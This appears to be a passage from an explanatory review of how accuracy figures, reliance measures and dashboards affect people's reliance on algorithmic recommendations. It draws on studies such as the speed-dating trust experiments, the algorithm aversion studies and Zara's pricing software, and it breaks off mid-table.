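# How performance metrics and audits shape reliance on algorithmic decisions

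## What accuracy figures measure and what reliance is

A performance metric is a number that summarises how well an algorithm's outputs match what turns out to be true. Hospitals, banks, courts and employers consult such numbers when they decide how far an algorithm should shape their judgments about patients, borrowers, defendants and applicants. In most of these settings the algorithm supplies a recommendation or a risk score, and a person makes the final decision. That person can rarely see how the algorithm arrived at its output, but they can see evidence of its past performance, often only a single accuracy figure. A dashboard displays how a model, its users or both are performing, so that people can watch changes and compare parts of the work. In an algorithm audit, an assessor checks the system against stated criteria in order to hold somebody accountable for it.

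### Where an accuracy figure comes from

Developers build a predictive model from past cases whose outcomes they already know. Testing the model on those same cases would overstate its accuracy, because a flexible model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some cases back and test the finished model on these held-out data. The model's stated accuracy is the share of held-out cases for which its output is correct. Its observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs that users see when the model is in use. The two may differ because the people the model is later used on may not resemble the people in the test.

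Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on cases from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which tests it on people from another place, period or setting. A hospital about to buy a tool should care mostly about external validation, because its own patients come from another setting.

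For a tool that answers yes or no, accuracy figures come from four counts. True positives (TP) are ill patients whom the tool flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients whom it misses. True negatives (TN) are healthy patients whom it clears, and false positives (FP) are healthy patients whom it flags. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill. The tool flags 40 of the ill patients and misses 10; it clears 855 of the healthy patients and flags 95. The last column shows a rival tool that never flags anyone.

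| Measure | Formula | The tool | A tool that never raises an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 895 / 1,000 = 89.5% | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 80% | 0 / 50 = 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 855 / 950 = 90% | 950 / 950 = 100% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 135 = 30% | undefined, as there are no alarms |

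A doctor who hears that a tool is "89.5% accurate" and assumes that nine in ten alarms are correct overestimates the alarms' reliability by a factor of three. The accuracy figure covers all 1,000 patients, and most of the correct outputs are for healthy people the tool did not flag. To judge an alarm, the doctor needs the positive predictive value, which covers only the 135 alarms.

The silent tool is 5.5 points more accurate, although it identifies no one who is ill. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk. Accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine. If a missed illness does nine times the harm of a false alarm, the tool's errors do 10 × 9 + 95 = 185 units of harm and the silent tool's do 50 × 9 = 450, which reverses the ranking. Van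 Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, a measure that includes such a weighting. It is the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, with the false positives scaled by their relative harm.

Positive predictive value also depends on the share of patients who are ill. If 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, 400 of the same tool's 450 alarms are right, or 89%, but its accuracy drops to 85%. Neither figure can be assumed to hold when the tool moves from a specialist clinic to a general practice, where the share of ill patients is different.

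Many tools produce a probability, and somebody chooses the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. Two further measures describe the probabilities themselves. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of all possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the ill patient has the higher estimate; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the average estimate in a group of patients with similar estimates matches the share who turn out to be ill. Among patients with an estimate of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the illness. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make the estimates useless for deciding on surgery.

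Van Calster and colleagues give an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In an external validation on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, but its estimates were too low overall. There were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, so its accuracy was 79%. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, presumably because the higher estimates pushed more benign tumours over the threshold. Accuracy also fell, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the uncorrected model.

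All these figures measure an algorithm working by itself. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that these figures do not show what happens once a person receives the output, because the algorithm then affects a patient only through that person's decision. With practice, people may also grow complacent, tire of alerts or learn where the tool fails. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with such changes.

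### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Recording people's decisions is therefore a much better way to measure reliance than asking them about trust.

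A decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is an override, and the adherence rate is the share of recommendations that people follow. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right.

Delegation goes further than relying on advice because it gives the algorithm the decision, either wholly or by default. A radiologist who reads every scan and usually agrees with the software is relying on it case by case, while a hospital that files unflagged scans unread has delegated the decision on those scans. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, count undesirable delegation as a form of over-reliance, alongside the acceptance of wrong outputs. Delegation can be hard for an outside observer to distinguish from case-by-case reliance, since an adherence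 rate of 99% may come from an attentive reader who nearly always agrees or from someone who clicks "confirm" without looking.

### Why an average does not settle a single case

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a person 80%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the algorithm is equally likely to err whether the person is right or wrong. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2 (0.1 × 0.2). Only the algorithm is right in 18, and only the person is right in 8.

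They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the algorithm is right in 18 of those, or 69%. When they agree, the shared answer is right in 72 cases out of 74, or 97%. The algorithm's stated 90% accuracy is an average over both situations, but the question of whether to override it only comes up when they disagree, and it is much less accurate in those cases.

Still, when the two disagree, the algorithm is right 69% of the time and the person 31%. A person with nothing else to go on therefore does best to follow the algorithm in every disagreement, and will be right 90% of the time overall.

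Independence is a strong assumption, because a hard case is often hard for everyone, and a model may have learned from the judgments of people with the same training as its user. If *c* is the share of all cases in which both the person and the algorithm are wrong, the algorithm is right in (0.20 − *c*) / (0.30 − 2*c*) of their disagreements. With *c* at 0.02, this gives the 69% above. With *c* at 0.06, they disagree in only 18% of cases, and the algorithm is right in 78% of those. At the maximum, 0.10, the person shares every one of the algorithm's errors, so the algorithm is right in every disagreement. Overlapping errors thus strengthen the case for following the algorithm when it disagrees, but they also make agreement less reliable. The shared answer is right 97% of the time with *c* at 0.02, 93% at 0.06, and 89% at 0.10.

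Private information, however, can be a reason to override the algorithm. The person's 80% is also an average. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on the half of cases where they feel sure, perhaps because they have talked to the patient and the algorithm has only the chart, and 65% of the time on the other half. Suppose also that the algorithm is right 90% of the time on both halves, with errors independent within each. When the two disagree, the algorithm is right only 32% of the time if the person feels sure, but 83% of the time if the person feels unsure. Overriding when sure and following when unsure gives 92.5% accuracy overall, which is higher than either achieves alone, but the gain depends entirely on the person's confidence matching their accuracy.

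Schemmer and colleagues make a similar distinction based on the type of error. If people can't detect a pattern in an algorithm's errors, they should always follow either the algorithm or their own judgment, whichever performs better on average. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic enough to spot.

### Measuring over-reliance

In the earlier example, the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, their errors are independent, and the person has no private information. If the person sides with the algorithm in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements, they are right in 85 cases out of 100, compared with 80 alone and 90 for the algorithm. They would do better by following the algorithm more often. The usual measures give conflicting assessments of this person.

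*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test under which reliance is excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is accurate. The person in the example passes, because they accept 87% of the advice and the algorithm is 90% accurate. Someone who accepts all of the advice fails, even though that is the best available policy for a person who has no way of spotting the algorithm's errors.

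The test also ignores which advice people accept. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an algorithm that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. If the person accepts the 7 right ones, all 10 final decisions are correct. If the person accepts all 3 wrong ones and overrides 3 right ones, only 4 are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general result that the range of possible final accuracy is widest when the acceptance rate equals the algorithm's accuracy. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of the decisions from an adherence rate that matches stated accuracy, even though such a rate looks well judged.

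Another test that Figliè and colleagues list compares how often a person accepts wrong advice with how often they accept right advice. Reliance counts as excessive if the rate for wrong advice is higher. The person in the example accepts 60% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice, so they pass. But much of this agreement is coincidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time without looking at the advice would be counted as accepting 20% of the wrong recommendations and 80% of the right ones, and would also pass.

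*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that arises from the same two percentages. Experiments often find that people with an algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and they diagnose over-reliance. Both can seem true in the example, where the person accepts 60% of wrong advice and rejects only 10% of right advice. This looks like serious over-reliance, but the person would do better by following the algorithm more.

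To rule out coincidental agreement, researchers ask people for their own answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Schemmer and colleagues use this procedure to define two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 1 on both.

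Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 online participants, who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. They chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants scored 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. The researchers take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because participants still gave up a right answer 28% of the time, about as often as they switched from a wrong answer to right advice. Someone who switched in three out of ten disagreements, regardless of who was right, would get similar scores. Participants in a group that also saw which words had influenced the algorithm switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which is at least some sign of discernment.

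Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking people for their own judgment before showing them the algorithm's output. They argue that many real workplaces don't record an independent judgment first, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The method has nonetheless become standard in research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In 20 of the 22, the subjects were lay people or crowd workers, so there is little evidence on how experts behave.

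Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the algorithm's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, so accepting wrong advice is not necessarily a mistake. In the example without private information, the rational decision-maker follows the algorithm in every disagreement. The person who follows it half the time therefore under-relies, which resolves the contradiction.

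Following the algorithm at the right rate does not guarantee the best accuracy. In the version with sure and unsure cases, the best policy follows the algorithm in 73% of disagreements. A person who follows it in a random 73% of disagreements reaches 87% accuracy instead of 92.5%. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss and report it separately from the loss due to following too often or too seldom. The two losses call for different remedies. The weakness of their approach is that an analyst needs the person's unaided answers, the algorithm's answers and the truth for enough cases to work out what the rational policy would have been, and few organisations have that data.

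When advice is a numerical estimate rather than a yes or no, researchers use the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measures how far people move toward the advice, but not whether they should have moved.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that all of these measures are hard to apply to large language models. A conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects an output, and an answer can be partly right. A user may adopt a model's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is not obvious whether that counts as reliance. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, whether people check the sources, and whether they achieve their goals.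 For personal advice, it may take weeks to find out whether they did.

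## How a stated accuracy figure affects people's reliance

Users often hear a model's stated accuracy before they see any of its outputs. As in the invented examples above, a person without private information does best to follow the model if it is more accurate overall than they are, and their own judgment otherwise. The difference between a 70% model and a 90% model should therefore matter only to someone whose own accuracy lies between the two. But people rarely know their own accuracy, and in experiments they take the figure into account without following this all-or-nothing policy.

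### The speed-dating experiments

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran the most direct test in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about both daters, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the one who gave the rating wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own.

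Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had made correct predictions for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same 40 dates. To keep the stated figures true, Yin and colleagues built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They never learned which predictions were wrong.

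The researchers recorded how often people's final predictions matched the model's (the adherence rate) and how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. They also asked people how much they trusted the model. The table shows the effect of stated accuracy as eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that the stated figure accounts for.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
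| --- | --- | --- |
| Adherence rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching after a disagreement | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant but small. Before feedback, people behaved much the same whether they saw no accuracy figure or one of 60% or 70%, and they followed the model more often when the figure was 90% or 95%.

Paying participants for correct predictions had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model, either before or after feedback. A randomly chosen half earned $0.10 for each correct final prediction, up to $4, on top of a flat $1.50.

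The drop after feedback is larger than 20 dates can justify. If the dates are the same kind of case as the earlier test, a 90% model that predicted 450 of the 500 held-out daters correctly, and then 16 of the 20 dates, has an overall accuracy of 89.6%. The same calculation moves a 60% model to 60.8%, so the gap between the two models should have barely changed. Instead, eta squared fell by more than three-quarters, which means that the differences between the groups shrank by roughly half. Participants knew only that the earlier test was "large", but they still seem to have given the 20 dates far more weight than such a small sample justified. That would make sense if they suspected that the test cases were unlike the dates in front of them, which is often a reasonable suspicion outside the laboratory.

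The feedback screen also showed people their own score, which gave them a reason to follow any of the models. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Adherence rose in every group after feedback, even among people who had read "95%" and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues conclude from an exploratory analysis that people mainly compare the model's observed accuracy with their own, which is the comparison that should matter. They suggest having people make some predictions on their own before using a model, to learn how accurate they are.

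Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. In one, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model was right on 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Before feedback, the stated figure affected reliance in both the 55% and 100% versions. After feedback, it still affected reliance among people who had seen the model get all 20 dates right, but it had no detectable effect among those who had seen it get 55% right.

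In the other experiment, which had 1,042 participants and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still influenced people who had seen the model score 55%. This suggests that a bad record does not cancel a good stated figure. Yin and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment missed a small remaining effect because the gap between 60% and 90% was too narrow. In the 1,042-person experiment, everyone saw identical predictions in the second half, and how often they followed them depended on the model's record in the first half, at both stated accuracies.

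Disappointment may also affect reliance. Among people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw an accuracy of 55%, even those who had scored below 55% themselves did not rely on the model significantly more afterwards.

### Do people misunderstand the percentage?

People may respond so weakly because they don't understand what an accuracy figure means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 online participants, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. They gave an initial answer, saw a system's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy saying the system was roughly as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine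 or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. People's final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the stated figure and 48% with an analogy, and the drop in the analogy group was statistically significant. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who followed it every time would have scored 70%.

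Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the system higher, but He and colleagues didn't test understanding objectively, so they can't show that anyone grasped the number better. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 32 commented on it favourably and 57 unfavourably, and 14 of the critics said the percentage was clear enough without it. In a second study, 248 people each worked with all three analogies. They were far less familiar with French trains (1.7 on a six-point scale) than with weather forecasts (5.1), but relied on the system equally with both. If the main obstacle were that people didn't understand the percentage, the more familiar comparison should have helped more.

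He and colleagues think it more likely that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people who judged the applications without advice were right 43% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Someone who wrongly believes they are right 80% of the time has good reason to override a 75% system, however well they understand the percentage. This explanation fits the speed-dating experiment, where adherence rose once people saw their own scores. It remains a guess, though, because the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing.

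The two studies conflict less than they seem to. As He and colleagues read the speed-dating results, people ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure or one of 60% or 70%, and about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%. The loan study used only one figure, 75%, which is close to the range where the speed-dating study also found no effect, so it can't show whether a higher figure would have changed anyone's mind about a loan.

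### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In the speed-dating experiment, people relied on the model more after learning it was wrong a fifth of the time. This seems to contradict the well-known finding in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application data to forecast MBA students' performance as a percentile among their classmates. Participants read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated statistical model for the same task, but received no accuracy figure. Some then saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

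In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not significant in one study. Seeing the model's forecasts also made people less likely to choose it in a task about ranking US states by airline passengers, where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing larger human errors mostly did not lower their confidence in the human.

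Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Its forecasts for the MBA students were off by about 23 percentile points on average, which probably surprised anyone who expected a sophisticated model to come close. But the participants' own forecasts were off by about 27 points, and they did not lose confidence in themselves in the same way.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite, that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. Half read that the estimate came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The weight of advice, which measures how far people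 moved from their first guess toward the estimate, was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

People can show appreciation in this sense and still rely too little on an algorithm. The estimate averaged the guesses of 415 people and was only one pound off, so it deserved much more than half the weight. People discounted it under either label, but less when they thought it came from an algorithm.

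Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared and whether participants saw errors. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, and their participants saw no errors. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also note that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. So people seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms, overrate their own judgment and lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it fail. Overrating their own judgment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect of visible errors when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

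People's starting opinion may also depend on the setting and the question. *In Praise of Computation* describes preliminary findings that, across diverse settings, people split about equally when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) argues that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. As a result, they might choose a worse forecaster over a better one. In an invented example, an algorithm is always off by 4 units, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm has the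 smaller average error, 4 against 5. But if someone's displeasure equals the square root of the error, it averages 2 with the algorithm and about 1.6 with the person, so they choose the person.

Preferring the forecaster with the better chance of a near-perfect answer is sensible when a near miss is worthless, as in a competition that rewards only exact answers. But it doesn't justify the choices in the 2015 studies. Most of their bonus schemes rewarded close forecasts, such as $1 for each MBA forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the model earned more than the participants ($1.78 against $1.38 in the first study). Participants who rejected the model for a better chance of a near-perfect answer were also mistaken, because the model had the better chance. The preference helps explain why seeing errors matters so much, since a few visible misses show that an algorithm won't be perfect,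 while people may still hope for perfection from a human.

Two differences from the forecasting experiments could explain why feedback increased reliance in the speed-dating experiment. The speed-dating participants saw two totals side by side and never saw an individual mistake. They could also accept or reject the model's advice one date at a time, whereas the forecasters had to commit to one source for the whole bonus round. Neither set of experiments separates the effects of these differences.

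### The timing and type of errors

People can form different impressions of two models with the same observed accuracy. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played the part of military operators or social media moderators while a classifier labelled 14 images. A control group saw no mistakes. For everyone else, the classifier made exactly one, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, so its accuracy was 13 out of 14. The mistake was either serious or minor, and came first, last or somewhere in between.

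When the mistake came on the last image, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 if it was serious and 3.35 if it was minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants who saw a mistake on the first image said their opinion had recovered as correct answers followed.

People have reason to care how serious a mistake is, because a plain accuracy figure leaves that out. But when a single mistake happens gives little information about a classifier that isn't changing. The timing effect may also be short-lived, since people rated their trust right after the last image, when a late mistake was fresh in their minds. Freel and colleagues report that late, serious mistakes significantly reduced trust only in the military setting. This is weak evidence that higher stakes make people less forgiving, because each of the 16 groups had only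 about 23 people and the overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting. The study also measured trust, not reliance.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of mistake a model made. Their 130 participants checked a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In every set of 15 pictures, it got five wrong and marked all five as low-confidence. For half of the participants, the mistakes were on pictures of cats and dogs, while for the rest they were on pictures of squirrels and other animals that participants knew the model had never learned to classify.

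People who saw the squirrels, an understandable mistake by the model, felt they better understood how it worked, although the difference was barely significant. They did not rate its performance higher or say they were more willing to rely on it. They also responded faster but corrected fewer of the errors.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Unlike a speed-dating model, which does one job, the same chatbot can correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied what people learn about such a system as they move between tasks. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order, with a simulated assistant. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so these rates don't measure what current models can do.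 In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

People carried their opinions of the assistant from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this link could exist because some people are consistently more optimistic than others. But in an analysis that left out the earlier ratings, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates, and optimism can't explain that because the order of tasks was random.

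Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. This standard seems too strict, since participants did not know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately, and someone who has seen an assistant do one job well has some reason to expect competence at another. But that expectation can be far too high, as when a person moves from a picture task where the assistant is 90% accurate to a grammar task where it is 30% accurate.

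Within each task, people's beliefs changed on average by about half the amount prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If someone's initial belief *m* carries as much weight as *n* earlier cases, the first new case should change it by (*outcome* − *m*) / (*n* + 1), where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, a person who starts at 70% and gives that belief the weight of ten cases should drop by 6.4 points after one error, but the average participant's response implies a drop of about 3. The researchers estimated *n* from people's answers to hypothetical questions, and noise in those answers may account for some of the shortfall.

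Such slow learning can coexist with algorithm aversion, in which a few errors put people off. Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm's errors with reactions to human errors, not with the reactions Bayes' rule would prescribe, so people could underreact to both and still react more strongly to the algorithm's. A modest loss of confidence can also change people's choice when they must rely entirely on either the algorithm or a human. In the first MBA study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. The lower figure was about equal to that group's confidence in their own forecasts, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

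In the assistant experiment, a 10-point increase in people's belief in the assistant's accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues did not give participants a stated accuracy for any task, but their results suggest that publishing a single impressive figure for a general-purpose assistant is risky, because users may apply it to work that the test did not cover.

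### How far these findings apply

Most participants were lay people working online for small payments, often for less than half an hour. The null result for stakes comes from a test with bonuses of at most $4, and Yin and colleagues warn that it may not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. Doctors also have information the model lacks and years of feedback, both of which can justify overriding it.

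Logg and colleagues found that 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The older experiments also reflect what people expected of algorithms at the time. Participants in 2015 judged a simple statistical model unlike anything most of them had seen, while people today have opinions formed by daily use of chatbots. If beliefs carry over between tasks, those opinions will affect how people read any new accuracy figure. The effects found in 2015 or 2019 may therefore be larger or smaller now, even if people still compare an algorithm with themselves and still react to visible errors.

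The most important gap in these experiments is that none varied who supplied the accuracy figure. It came from a neutral researcher, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A hospital or an employer usually gets the figure from a company that wants to sell the system and may have chosen the test. Buyers and users might discount such a figure heavily or accept it as readily as the participants did.

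## How dashboards and feedback displays affect reliance

A stated accuracy figure comes from a single test. Once an algorithm is in use, people can also follow its performance on a dashboard or find out after each case whether it was right. The design of these displays affects how much people rely on the algorithm and how carefully they check it.

### How a dashboard is built

A dashboard can show accuracy only after the true outcomes are known, which may take hours for a delivery forecast and years for a mortgage. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A designer who wants daily figures may therefore measure what is easy to count, such as the number of cases processed or how often staff follow the algorithm's recommendations.

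The designer then decides how to combine the results across cases and over time. For example, a bank might use an algorithm to check 1,000 transactions a month for fraud.

| Customers | Correct in January | Correct in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established (800 transactions) | 720 (90%) | 740 (92.5%) |
| New (200 transactions) | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) |
| All (1,000 transactions) | 890 (89%) | 890 (89%) |

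The overall figure is the same in both months, even though errors on new customers rose from 30 to 50. Averaging over time can also hide a decline. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time for eleven months and 70% of the time in the twelfth still averages about 88% over the year.

Finally, the designer sets thresholds, often marked with colours. Suppose the bank's dashboard shows any figure below 80% in red. The overall figure stays well above that, but a separate figure for new customers would be red in June. A busy manager will look at the red figures first, so the choice of groups and thresholds largely determines which failures anyone notices.

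Splitting the figures more finely produces false alarms when the groups are small. If a group has only 20 transactions a month and the algorithm's true accuracy on it is 85%, the measured accuracy will fall below 80% about one month in six by chance. Managers who investigate several such alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them. Displaying the number of cases beside each percentage would help.

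### Price recommendations at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a case where the choice of metrics seems to have affected reliance. At the end of each season, the fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country sets the price cuts. Managers used to work from a weekly report on sales and inventory. It showed what share of each category of stock had been sold and how long the rest would last at the current rate of sales, but it didn't show revenue. Managers usually cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale.

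A shop can earn more by leaving some stock unsold. For example, a shop with 100 coats might sell 80 at €40, for €3,200, or all 100 at €30, for €3,000. Zara introduced software that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximise revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

Zara expected managers to follow the software's price recommendations willingly, since their pay depended on revenue. But in the winter 2010 sale, the adherence rate was 61% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the median decision was a 20% cut. Each extra week that stock would take to run out raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. This is consistent with managers still trying to clear their stock. The software's screen still displayed the old inventory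 figures prominently.

In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue measure to the screen, showing the sale's revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no detectable effect on adherence. In summer 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by 9 to 10 percentage points relative to countries with Zara-owned stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers could not interpret the revenue measure until they had something to compare it with.

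That explanation is plausible, but the study was not a randomised experiment. Every country received both changes at the same time, so the comparison group saw the new screens too. Managers of Zara-owned stores had helped to develop the software, and according to UCLA Anderson Review they were already considering the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen. Franchise managers may have been catching up with them, although they showed no sign of it after the first change. Adherence rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 5 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

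The evidence on revenue is weaker. The revenue measure was higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but this comparison has no control group, and much else could have changed in three years. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that following the recommendations raises revenue.

### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

The Zara managers had to choose between measures of different goals, while other displays combine several measures of one algorithm's reliability. Many models produce a confidence score for each prediction, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. The score seems more useful than overall accuracy for deciding whether to override a particular prediction.

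Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested how people combine a model's confidence scores with its accuracy. They gave 1,224 online participants the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used, with a confidence score next to each prediction. The eight groups covered every combination of low (0.5 to 0.8) or high (0.8 to 1) confidence scores, a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 dates. Participants learned the model's observed accuracy and their own before predicting 20 more dates.

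The table gives the effect of the higher level of each factor on those last 20 dates. The effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
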